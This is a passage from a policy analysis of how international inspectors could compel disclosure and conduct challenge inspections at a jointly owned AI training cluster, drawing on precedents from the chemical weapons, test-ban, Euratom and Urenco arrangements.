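The UN Security Council can bind a state that objects, because all UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. Once the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can order a state to open its sites and records.

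In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687. The resolution required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons, longer-range missiles and nuclear weapons material within 15 days, and to accept on-site inspections. A new UN Special Commission carried out most of this work, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear part.

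Iraq had little choice but to accept, because the formal ceasefire depended on it. It still hid a great deal. In September 1991 Iraqi guards kept a team of inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team would not give up documents about the nuclear programme. Iraq did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995. That August it handed over a huge store of papers, after the official who had run its weapons programmes defected to Jordan. Some of the most important records took four years to appear, even though the inspectors had about as strong a legal mandate as anyone could write.

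A state hosting a pooled cluster could not refuse a Security Council order for disclosure by citing a data embassy agreement or immunities like CERN's, because duties under the UN Charter prevail over duties under other treaties. The Council can also require every state to pass laws, as it did in Resolution 1540 of 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Its orders are addressed to states, so the host state would still have to make the cluster's operator comply.

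The obstacle is the veto that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each hold over the Council's decisions, which also need nine of its 15 votes. Each can veto even an order aimed at itself, because the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on peaceful settlement. If A were one of the five, it could block an order about X's run, and B and H would escape the order too. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so the veto would protect the clusters that matter most. Even without a veto, the process can be slow. The IAEA can refer violations to the Council, but *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes such cases as contentious and time-consuming.

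### Consent written in advance

The partners could agree to disclosure before any of them has something to hide. Chemical inspections offer a precedent in facility agreements, which set out how inspectors will work at a particular site. Australia's minister must sign one with the OPCW for certain sites that make the most dangerous chemicals. In the United States, a facility agreement can replace the default inspection procedures, according to govinfo's *Procedures for inspections*. Governments make these agreements, but an AI body would also want companies to sign.

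Three kinds of contract could contain the consent. In the founding agreement, the owners could promise to let the body enter and see the logs, and give up any veto over disclosure. The tenancy contracts could require X and Y to accept the release of their job records and to leave a copy of their keys with a custodian. In its sales contracts, the chip supplier could require buyers to accept inspection and to impose the same condition on anyone they resell to. Chips already in use would not carry this condition.

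Courts usually let only the parties to a contract enforce it, so the body would have to sign the contract or be named in it as a beneficiary. It could then take a dispute to arbitration. More than 170 states have joined the New York Convention of 1958, under which their courts enforce arbitration awards made abroad, with a few exceptions. The body could therefore enforce an award against a company wherever the company had assets, without using H's courts.

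However, a tribunal may award money instead of the log the body wants, and a company with enough to hide might choose to pay. If A made disclosure a crime, X would have a strong defence, at least in A's own courts, which can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with public policy. State property, especially military property, is also usually immune from seizure.

Two AI companies have tried something similar on a small scale. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,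 though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Agreements like these can produce findings that are unfavorable to the company. METR used internal data for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it also concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster, so the public had to rely on the judgment of the METR staff who had seen it.

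A redaction clause would hamper an AI body much more if it covered what inspectors see than if it covered only what they publish. The body could work with limits on publication, since its members might accept a confidential finding, but it could do little with a log that X had edited first. Anthropic and OpenAI also chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms, and each was opening its own records. On a pooled cluster, X could consent only for itself, and not to the disclosure of the operator's logs or Y's files.

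### Market conditions

States can also pressure a cluster by closing their markets to its products. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies, for how well they regulate civilian AI. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those uncertified states.

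The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it leaves bans to national regulators. If the American regulator finds a country's oversight inadequate, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States.

Penalties of this kind often fail because each government would rather leave the punishing to others. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring each state to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. The restrictions would then apply by default, and governments would have to act to stop them. The scheme could still collapse if a few large markets left.

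To qualify, a state might have to license any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and any model that takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Data-centre operators would account for their chips and report customers who train frontier models. The three-owner cluster and X's run each exceed those example limits a hundredfold, so H's regulator would already have much of the evidence before anyone asked for it.

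Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. This is some evidence that trade links help, but it does not prove that trade penalties would make an AI treaty work, because governments may sign trade treaties mainly when they already intend to comply.

On a pooled cluster, certification would give the partners a reason to watch one another. If H lost its certificate, X and Y could both lose sales because they trained their models there, so A and B would probably press H to regain it. But a customs officer cannot tell which model wrote a piece of software, and a large economy might decide it could do without a certificate. The proposal also excludes military AI, and A's defence ministry has no exports to lose.

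### Binding everyone in the three-owner cluster

The table applies the five methods to the cluster in H. It assumes that A, B and H are outside the EU and have ratified a disclosure treaty, and that X and Y sell their models in Europe.

| | Treaty and national laws | EU AI Act | Security Council order | Advance consent | Market conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, under H's law | No | Only through H | Yes, if it signs | Pressure through H |
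| X and Y | Yes, under the laws of A and B | Yes, for models on the EU market | Only through A and B | Yes, unless their home state forbids it | They may lose sales |
| A's defence ministry | Only if A's law covers it | No | Only through A | On paper, but hard to enforce | No |
| States A, B and H | Yes | No | Yes, without a veto | Yes, if they sign | They may lose trade |

A treaty with laws in all three states comes closest to covering everyone, but it leaves the building and the operator's logs under H's control. Job logs are small, so the founding agreement could partly solve this by having the operator send an encrypted copy every day to archives in A and B. The owners could split the key into three shares, one for each state, so that any two would open the copies.

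Suppose H then refuses to cooperate. A and B could open the logs together, and A could order X to produce its code and a checkpoint. The body could then compare the size of the run recorded in the log with an estimate based on the model. But it could not count the chips, and it would have to trust logs written by an operator subject to H's law. The daily copies would make it harder to rewrite an old log, but they would not reveal a job the operator had never recorded.

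If A refused instead, the body could not read X's code unless the custodian with the spare key was outside A. If B refused, the body would lose little besides Y's files, because B would already have given up its veto.

A ministry of defence would dislike the split key because B and H could use their two shares to read about its jobs whenever they wanted. The owners could add a fourth share, held by the body, and require it for every opening, so that nobody could look without the body's agreement.

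The founding agreement would be safer as a treaty between the three states than as a contract under H's law, which H's parliament could change. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The duty to keep and release old records should also continue for some years after a partner leaves. A member can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice, and a dispute over access could easily last longer than that.

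None of this would do much to compel disclosure from A's defence ministry. The Australian act binds the government but protects it from prosecution, and a similar AI law would give the ministry a duty to disclose but no penalty for failing to do so. B and H would have the most influence before the ministry became a tenant. They could refuse it a tenancy unless its jobs went through the operator's scheduler like everyone else's, so that the shared log at least recorded how many chips it used and for how long.

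## How an inspection is opened and what inspectors may see

Suppose A, B and H have passed all the laws a disclosure treaty needs, and C, a fourth member, suspects developer X of training a banned model on their cluster. C wants a challenge inspection within days, but treaties differ widely on how many governments must agree before one can start.

### Three rules for starting an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no one has to approve an inspection. Under Article IX (reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*), C would send its request to the OPCW's Director-General, who checks that it is complete and starts preparing, and to the OPCW's 41-state Executive Council. The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, but can do so only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive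 or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision.

Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, because three quarters of the council's 41 members is 30.75. If both of the excluded states sit on the council, 39 members can vote, so nine can let the inspection go ahead by voting against stopping it, abstaining or staying away, which leaves only 30 others. If only one excluded state sits on the council, it takes ten members, and if neither does, it takes eleven. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law student's article, Greengarden gives the number as eleven without allowing for the exclusions.

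The nuclear test ban treaty, whose text is in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), has the opposite default. An inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council, so 22 members can block one by withholding their votes. A government that abstains to avoid offending anybody can therefore help to block an inspection, whereas under the chemical rule abstaining helps the inspectors. The test ban treaty is not yet in force, so nobody has tried its rule.

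The strictest rule for opening an inspection is in a draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to halt work towards AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with an Executive Council that would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and either could block an inspection. The draft doesn't stop a member from voting on an inspection of its own territory, so a suspected state could have a veto.

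Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the chemical ones, but they reversed the part that makes the chemical ones hard to stop. They doubt that either of the two states with the most chips would join an agreement it could not control, and they expect each to keep checking the other with its own spies and satellites. That may be realistic, but the inspections would then work least well against those two states.

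The draft also requires both the inspected state and the requesting state to approve the inspectors, and it allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on any one member's territory. The chemical convention doesn't limit the number of challenge inspections. Under the convention, a state can reject a person on the OPCW's general list of inspectors, but it can't remove anyone from the team once it has been told of an inspection. Citizens of the requesting and inspected states can't serve on the team.

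### Which state is the inspected one

All three rules come from treaties, or a draft treaty, written mainly for cases with one suspected state. For the cluster in H, the chemical weapons rule would bar C and H from voting but let A and B vote, although A and B each own part of the cluster and A is X's home state.

With 41 members, letting A and B vote matters little, because they would need 29 allies among the other 37 voters to stop the inspection. If the treaty excluded them too, the inspection would go ahead if seven members refused to block it, instead of nine. Under the test ban rule, excluding A and B would make no difference unless the treaty also lowered the threshold, because the inspection would still need 30 votes in favour. Under a consensus rule, however, excluding them would be decisive. If A were the United States, it could protect X by itself on MIRI's two-member council.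 If it lost its vote, China would decide alone, and the United States would be unlikely to sign a treaty that allowed this.

According to OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, when one state keeps a facility on another's territory, the state that the facility belongs to is the inspected state, with all the rights and duties of one. The other state, which the convention calls the "Host State", is responsible for helping the inspectors reach the facility and do their work. The OPCW notifies both states at the same time.

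If A's defence ministry had its tenth of the chips in a data embassy, A would be the inspected state for that part of the building. H would be only the host, so it could vote on the inspection, because the convention excludes only the requesting and inspected states from the vote. If A had not joined the treaty, H would have to take "all necessary measures" to get the inspectors in, and if it failed, it would have to show that it had tried.

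These rules fit the ordinary case less well. A company under H's law owns the cluster, so H would be the inspected state and A and B would have no special duties, even though X keeps its encryption keys in A. If the three states had built the cluster as a treaty organisation like CERN, H would probably still be the inspected state, because the building is on its territory, but H could not let anyone in without the director's consent.

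An AI treaty could instead treat every state whose companies or agencies hold the evidence as an inspected state. A would then lose its vote and have to help the inspectors obtain X's code. But A would also gain an inspected state's right to protect its secrets, and the inspectors would have to negotiate access to the same room with two or three governments.

### From the warning to the door

C's request must name the state and the site, identify the rule H may have broken, and include the information behind the suspicion. The procedure then follows the timetable in Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. H must get at least 12 hours' notice of the location before the team lands. The table gives the latest time for each step at a site that H has never declared, assuming the minimum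 notice and a dispute at every stage.

| Hours after the warning | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The team lands at an agreed airport or other point of entry |
| 24 | H starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 36 | H accepts the boundary C asked for or proposes another |
| 48 | H brings the team to the boundary, and inspectors take over the watch on the exits |
| 120 | H gives the team access inside |
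| 204 | The inspection ends, unless H agrees to extend it |

Most of the delay comes from the argument over the perimeter. C draws it at least ten metres outside any building. H may propose a different one, but it must contain all of C's. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the fence, H's perimeter is used. H may prefer a larger perimeter because it keeps the inspectors further from the building while they wait and gives them more ground to search afterwards.

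Inspectors can enter a site much sooner if the state has already declared it as a chemical weapons or chemical industry facility. The boundary is usually settled in advance, the state must bring the team there within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing before entry may take no more than three hours. Inspectors could be inside 39 hours after the warning, compared with 120 hours for an undeclared site. This is a good reason for an AI treaty to make states declare all their large clusters, with site plans, long before anyone suspects a violation.

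Even 39 hours is a long time in computing. The whole cluster, at the speed assumed earlier, does 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so it could reach the MIRI draft's limit in an afternoon:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 25,000 seconds ≈ 7 hours

With its tenth of the cluster, the ministry would need about 70 hours to complete a banned run. It could start the run after being warned of an inspection and finish before the inspectors entered.

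X could also remove the evidence. A 100-gigabit-per-second line would carry a two-terabyte checkpoint out of the building in 160 seconds. The convention's exit monitoring covers vehicles but exempts private cars and people leaving on foot, so an engineer could take the same checkpoint home in a pocket. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let officials search people as well as vehicles on their way out. It would give H only 24 hours to open the site once the council had approved an inspection, but it sets no deadline for the council's decision. Inspectors would also need to monitor the network for data leaving by cable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) mentions joint monitoring of a data centre's traffic as a way to detect model parameters being sent out.

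Chemical inspectors can sometimes wait years and still find evidence. Greengarden reports that a forensic team found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after an attack, although chlorine can vanish within days. Log entries can vanish in seconds, unless someone outside the site already holds a copy or a cryptographic fingerprint of them. Chips are much harder to remove secretly. At eight to a server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers, and nobody could move that many past a camera unnoticed.

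### What the inspected state may cover

Once the team is at the site, H's staff brief it with a map and point out what they consider sensitive. The team writes a plan listing the areas it wants to enter, and the two sides negotiate over each one, a process called managed access. Part X requires H to allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to H's constitutional rules on property and searches. H may also take the measures it needs to protect national security, but may not use them to hide a violation.

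H can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and let only one inspector into a particular room. It can limit the analysis of a chemical sample to checking for banned substances, so that the result does not reveal a commercial recipe. It can also insist on random selection, where inspectors choose which buildings or rooms to enter, up to a set number.

Random selection works better than it may sound, provided that the violation is spread out. Suppose the cluster fills 100 rooms, a secret run occupies ten of them, and the inspectors may pick any 20. The chance that they miss all ten is:

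(80/100) × (79/99) × … × (71/91) ≈ 0.095

Inspectors would find at least one of the ten rooms about 90% of the time. If the violation were in a single room, they would find it only 20% of the time. H could therefore reasonably ask for random selection in a search for a large training run, but not in a search for one hidden server.

Whenever H covers something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the covered thing is not part of a violation. It might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors cannot force it to do more, but they can report how much access they got and whether it was enough to do their job.

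An AI treaty could not simply copy these rules. The convention lets a state cover or log off computers, since inspectors at a chemical plant have seldom come to see them. At a cluster, the computers are what the inspectors have come to see, and H could cover all of them in 100 rooms while still obeying the convention. The AI treaty would need a list of things that nobody may cover, such as chip serial numbers, the cables between racks, the electricity meters and the scheduler's log.

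The rule about chemical samples is more useful. H and the body could agree on a program that reads the full log and reports only whether any job exceeded the treaty's limit. But OPCW inspectors may not operate a facility and must ask its staff to do so, and H can turn away equipment that is not on a list approved in advance. Under similar rules, the operator would run the program while the inspectors watched, and the body would have to get the program onto the approved list well before an inspection required it.

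### X's racks, logs and staff

It may not be obvious which racks in a shared cluster are X's, because a scheduler can give a job different chips each time it runs. The inspectors would therefore want to see the whole cluster, including the ministry's 10,000 chips. H would probably cover those chips at A's request. It could then lift the covers far enough for inspectors to count the chips and check for cables running to X's part of the network, and give them the electricity readings for those rooms. Readings that showed the chips idle throughout X's run would be strong evidence that X had not used them, but if the chips were busy, inspectors could not tell from the readings what they were running.

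The inspectors could also check whether anyone had interfered with monitoring devices on the chips. Belfield suggests limiting inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks for this purpose, so that inspectors learn as little as possible about how a developer works. If someone had tampered with one server in every hundred, a random sample of 300 out of the 12,500 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time:

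1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This tells the inspectors whether they can trust the monitors, but not what the chips did before the monitors were fitted.

The operator could hand over every log entry under X's account and replace the other tenants' names with codes, leaving their chip counts and times visible. The inspectors could then compare the total chip-hours logged with what the cluster could supply. Over the 32 days of X's run, 100,000 chips could supply 76.8 million chip-hours. X's 90,000 chips account for 69.1 million of them and the ministry's for the other 7.7 million. If the log listed only 60 million chip-hours while the meters showed the cluster at full load, the operator would have to explain the gap.

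The totals would still balance if X had run part of its work under the ministry's account. To rule that out, someone would have to examine the ministry's jobs, and A would object. One compromise is to let a single inspector, acceptable to both A and the body, see the entries and report only whether they include work for X. The convention allows a state, in exceptional cases, to give only individual inspectors access. The arrangement depends entirely on one person's honesty and skill, but the body would learn less if A refused all access.

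X's code would stay encrypted without A's help, even if H did everything the treaty asked of it.

Staff might not tell inspectors much. Under OPCW rules, inspectors can interview anyone who works at the facility, with an official of the inspected state in the room. The official can object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the state in writing, and the team can record any refusal in its report. An operator's engineer might explain how the scheduler works in front of an official from H, but one who had helped to hide a run would be very unlikely to admit it there. Most of X's own staff would be in A, beyond the inspectors' reach. The MIRI draft would deal with them separately, by having the United States and China interview AI researchers, with the researchers' home state allowed to watch.

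Inspectors could do much of this with present technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites an auditing framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues whose highest level combines short-notice visits with hardware checks, destructive tests on sample chips and monitoring designed to catch active deception. Brundage and colleagues do not think that level is feasible yet. A team could therefore count H's chips now, but it might not catch an operator who had prepared carefully to deceive it.

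### A power that nobody has used

No state had requested a chemical challenge inspection by 2020, according to Greengarden, and there is no sign that any has since. The OPCW still keeps a team ready, and its Director-General reported to the council on its readiness in July 2025, in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

States have sometimes suspected a violation without requesting an inspection. In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent but never asked for an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, a weapons expert whom Greengarden cites, thought the United States might not have wanted to reveal its intelligence, since a request must include the information that prompted it. A state may also fear that the other side will demand an inspection in return. And if inspectors find nothing,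 perhaps because the evidence is gone, the suspected state can claim to have been cleared.

Members also disagree about whether they must consult each other before requesting an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must first try every form of consultation. The European Union says consultation is optional, and the drafting history supports this view, since negotiators changed "shall make every effort" to "should, whenever possible, first make every effort". Under Article IX, a state has up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. If C had to wait for an answer before every inspection, X would have up to ten more days to remove evidence.

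In April 2018 the United States, France and Britain bombed three Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons, without first asking for a challenge inspection of any of them. OPCW inspectors had visited one of the sites, the Barzah research centre, twice under a separate council decision and had reported nothing suspicious. But Syria knew about the first visit more than five weeks in advance, and the inspectors did not see every area.

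Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (May 2026) reported that an OPCW team, backed by the new authorities, had searched undeclared sites and found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets. No one can know whether a challenge inspection would have found them years earlier. Greengarden thought the United States should have requested one, but accepted that Assad might have refused to let the team in.

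How far the same fears would hold back C depends on what it is looking for. It might find an undeclared cluster without risking any secret source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists satellite and infrared images, suppliers' documents and news reports as ways to spot a hidden data centre. But these only show that a building exists, so a suspicion about one tenant's run inside a known cluster would more likely depend on a secret source.

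A partner in a pooled cluster may well be the best-informed accuser but also the least willing. B, as a part-owner, might know more than C and could request an inspection itself. But inspectors would then look through the same logs that list Y's jobs, and B would have to keep running the cluster with A and H afterwards. If the council decided that B had abused its right, it could also consider making B pay some of the cost.

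### What states would disclose without being asked

If states rarely dare to accuse one another, a treaty gets more from duties that apply to every state at all times. The MIRI draft relies mainly on such duties. It covers any linked set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would have 120 days to move all such sets into declared sites and send a register of them to the treaty's technical body. The register would list each site's location, the types and numbers of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. States would update it at least every 90 days.

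A state would also have to give 14 days' notice before it moved AI chips, even within its own borders, and wait for approval. Inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would still be counted until the technical body certified their destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as scrap and install them somewhere else.

Inspectors would need a way to check the register between visits. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors jointly watch the gates through which chips enter and leave, and install their own cameras inside, aimed at the chips. They think states could have the gate monitoring working in less than two years. Baker and colleagues add a check borrowed from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors compare the building with its plans to make sure it has no hidden room for undeclared machines.

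The draft's rules for training runs go further, requiring anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP to report it in advance through their government, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The technical body's staff could examine the code and data under supervision, either at the site or through a secure system that logged what they looked at, but could not take copies away. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would each have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could ask for checkpoints during the run.

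X gains by delaying a challenge inspection, because the evidence may disappear while the governments argue. Under the draft's routine rules, a developer that did not give enough access could not start its run, so delay would hurt X. This would put much more pressure on X than a fine. It works only for runs that X declares, so the body would still need the register, the cameras and occasional challenge inspections to find undeclared runs.

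The draft also imposes a very strict ban, though. X's run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be a hundred times over the limit, and many models already on the market exceed it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and they describe their numbers as guesses. Governments that did not want a ban could still adopt the register, the notice of transfers and the supervised reading of code, with whatever thresholds they could agree on.

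A pooled cluster would need a rule for who reports what. The draft makes each state responsible for chips and companies "within its jurisdiction". State H would clearly file the register. Company X's run takes place in H, but X is from state A, so both states might have to report the run, or each might leave it to the other. The simplest solution would be to require both to report it and to treat any difference between their reports as grounds for a visit.

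At sites that matter to national security, such as A's ministry, the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors, but it does not exempt these sites. If the technical body could not satisfy itself that chips were not being used for banned work, their owners would have to switch them off, and inspectors or another approved method would confirm that they stayed off. A could then keep its secrets, but it would have 10,000 chips it could not use.

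## How jointly run nuclear plants were opened to inspectors

Several governments have had to let foreign inspectors into uranium enrichment plants that held secret technology, including some plants owned by more than one state. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power stations or about 90% for a bomb. Fast-spinning machines called centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level, so their owners hide the designs from states that might want a weapon, as well as from competitors.

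A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor in the 1970s, took designs home to Pakistan and later sold old parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. Iraq declined Khan's offer but, with help from disaffected German engineers, built and tested a modified version of an old European design, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

### Urenco and the centrifuge halls

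That design came from Urenco, the company through which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands pooled their centrifuge work under a treaty signed at Almelo in 1970. Its plants are at Almelo in the Netherlands, Capenhurst in England and Gronau in Germany. Many parties had to agree on how inspectors would work there. The Dutch and the West Germans had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material, while Britain, which had nuclear weapons, could choose which plants to offer. Euratom, the European nuclear community, had its own inspectors. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision Approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) shows that even the detailed terms for Britain went to ministers of the other member states for approval.

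IAEA inspectors asked to enter the Almelo plant and were refused, a former IAEA negotiator recalls in *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview from PNNL, an American national laboratory. He says the inspectors could work outside, but from there they could not give assurances that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it further.

The arithmetic of enrichment helps explain why. A centrifuge neither creates nor destroys uranium, so everything that goes in must come out, either as enriched product or as a depleted remainder called tails. If natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, the product 4% and the tails 0.3%, then

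feed ÷ product = (4 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3) ≈ 9

A plant that ships one tonne of product should have used about nine tonnes of uranium and kept about eight tonnes of tails. Inspectors can check this by weighing and sampling material in the storage yard, without seeing a centrifuge. But the amounts would still balance if the operator brought in undeclared uranium, enriched it and removed all of it. In work completed in 1975, American researchers tried to detect this at the perimeter with seven methods of monitoring packages. None was entirely satisfactory, because the methods either revealed something about the centrifuges or could fail if a package contained shielding.

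In November 1980 the three Urenco states, the United States, Japan and Australia joined the two inspectorates in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. Menzel, who led the American delegation, writes in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* that they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" after two and a half years. Inspectors would enter the centrifuge halls a few times a year, on days the operator could not predict.

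*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes short-notice inspections of centrifuge halls. Inspectors visit between 4 and 14 times a year, usually entering within two hours of telling the national authorities. They look for equipment that could feed in or draw off undeclared uranium, and for new pipes that would connect groups of centrifuges in series, which is one way to reach weapons grade. They compare the hall with an album of reference photographs. Because the album contains sensitive design details, it stays at the plant in a locked enclosure, under one seal from the national authorities and another from the IAEA, so that neither side can open it alone or swap a photograph unnoticed.

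Inspectors do not need to see the rotors, bearings and other inner parts, which stay hidden in their casings. Operators may cover instrument displays that would reveal how they run the machines. Cameras are generally not allowed in the halls, and operators seldom let inspectors draw gas from the pipes there. Inspectors instead accept samples from elsewhere in the plant, radiation readings taken through the pipe wall, and cloth swipes that pick up stray uranium dust.

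*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses released government papers to show that the three Urenco states could not agree on a common position for much of the first year of the talks. By late 1981, London and Bonn feared that the Dutch would carry out a threat to settle terms for Almelo on their own. Walker concludes that joint ownership slowed the talks, but that the collaboration was worth more for preventing the spread of weapons than a quicker deal with the Dutch alone.

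The partners probably accepted the result because it bound their competitors too. All six governments committed to the same approach for their present and future centrifuge plants, even though Britain and the United States had no treaty duty to do so. By December 1984 the commercial centrifuge plants at Capenhurst were among those designated for IAEA inspection, according to Hansard (1984), the record of the British parliament. If the Dutch and Germans alone had opened their centrifuge halls, they would have taken a commercial risk that the American and British plants did not face.

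Urenco staff members Baker, Dekker and colleagues (1994) wrote in *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* that, in about nine years of visits, inspectors had been able to confirm that the plants made only low-enriched uranium. But Urenco expected one of its Almelo plants to have nearly 50% more capacity than planned, in 20% fewer halls, so each hall would do almost twice as much work. Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, simulated the misuse of large modern plants and found that inspectors would have trouble detecting it in time. In its guide for plant designers, the IAEA also acknowledges weaknesses in the Hexapartite model and warns that some plants could make a significant quantity of weapons-usable uranium faster than people used to assume.

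One answer was an instrument that watches the pipes between visits. It counts gamma rays from the uranium-235 in a pipe and works out the gas pressure from how much of an X-ray beam the gas absorbs. With a calibration constant K,

enrichment = K × uranium-235 signal ÷ pressure

Inspectors use the reading as a yes-or-no test of whether the uranium is low-enriched. Urenco wanted the detector where the pipe leaves the hall, so that inspectors could service it without going in. A version of the detector monitored eight groups of centrifuges at Capenhurst from July 1992. The company worried most about false alarms, which would take a lot of work to resolve and cast unfair doubt on the plant. Someone could also remove gas upstream of the detector, so inspectors would still need seals or cameras on any outlet there.

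### Euratom's right of entry

European inspectors have a power at Almelo and Gronau that the IAEA lacks. Article 81 of the 1957 Euratom treaty (*Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 2016) gives the Commission's inspectors access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. The Commission has to consult a state only before an inspector's first assignment there. State officials may accompany inspectors but may not delay the inspection. Governments consented to this when they joined, so neither an operator nor a co-owner can veto a visit.

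If someone resists, the Commission must ask the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the President has three days to decide. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards. The state concerned must then make sure the inspectors get in. The whole cluster in H could do about 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, so an AI treaty would need the emergency order at least as much as the ordinary one.

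Article 83 lets the Commission punish companies directly. It can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put a company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. In 1990 it put part of Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a fuel factory at Lingen in Germany, under administration for four months because the company had sent enriched uranium to the United States without declaring it. The company challenged the order in court and lost.

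Placing a pooled cluster's operator under an administrator would work better than a fine, because the administrator could instruct staff to hand over the logs. But the Commission and the state must choose the administrator together, so an uncooperative host state could delay the appointment. An appeal also suspends the sanction unless the court orders immediate enforcement, and the logs might be lost in the meantime.

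Inspectors sometimes have the right to enter a site but still can't check what is there. In 2004 the Commission ordered Britain to produce a plan for an old fuel pond at Sellafield, because murky water and high radiation kept inspectors from checking what was in it. Inspectors in H would have much the same problem if they could enter the room with X's disks but had no keys to decrypt them.

Article 84 of the Euratom treaty bars inspectors from following material intended for defence while a plant is specially processing it, or once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. The exclusion applies to the material rather than the whole site, which complicates inspections at sites that do both civil and military work. In 1986 a British minister told parliament that inspectors had only limited access to part of the Springfields uranium works and to some reprocessing areas at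 Sellafield (Hansard, 1986). Those areas had joint civil and military purposes, and officials were still negotiating with Euratom over how to inspect the civil material there, so some civil work also escaped full inspection for a time.

Euratom's power to inspect also depends on membership. Some inspections in Britain had been joint visits by Euratom and the IAEA, according to the UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections*. After Britain left Euratom, its inspectors lost their right to enter Urenco's plant at Capenhurst, although Urenco's owners still came from the same three countries. The IAEA kept inspecting under a separate agreement with Britain. A pooled cluster whose partners had accepted only one inspectorate would have no such backup if its host state left the treaty.

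### Brazil, Argentina and the panels at Resende

Brazil and Argentina own their plants separately but share an inspectorate. During the 1970s and 1980s, each developed enrichment outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and worried about what the other was doing. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and a commission with two members from each country oversees the agency.

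That December the two states signed the Quadripartite Agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, and it took effect in 1994. The IAEA inspects the same plants as ABACC and draws its own conclusions, but the two inspectorates coordinate to avoid needless duplication. A plant's government and both inspectorates must therefore agree on the detailed terms for that plant.

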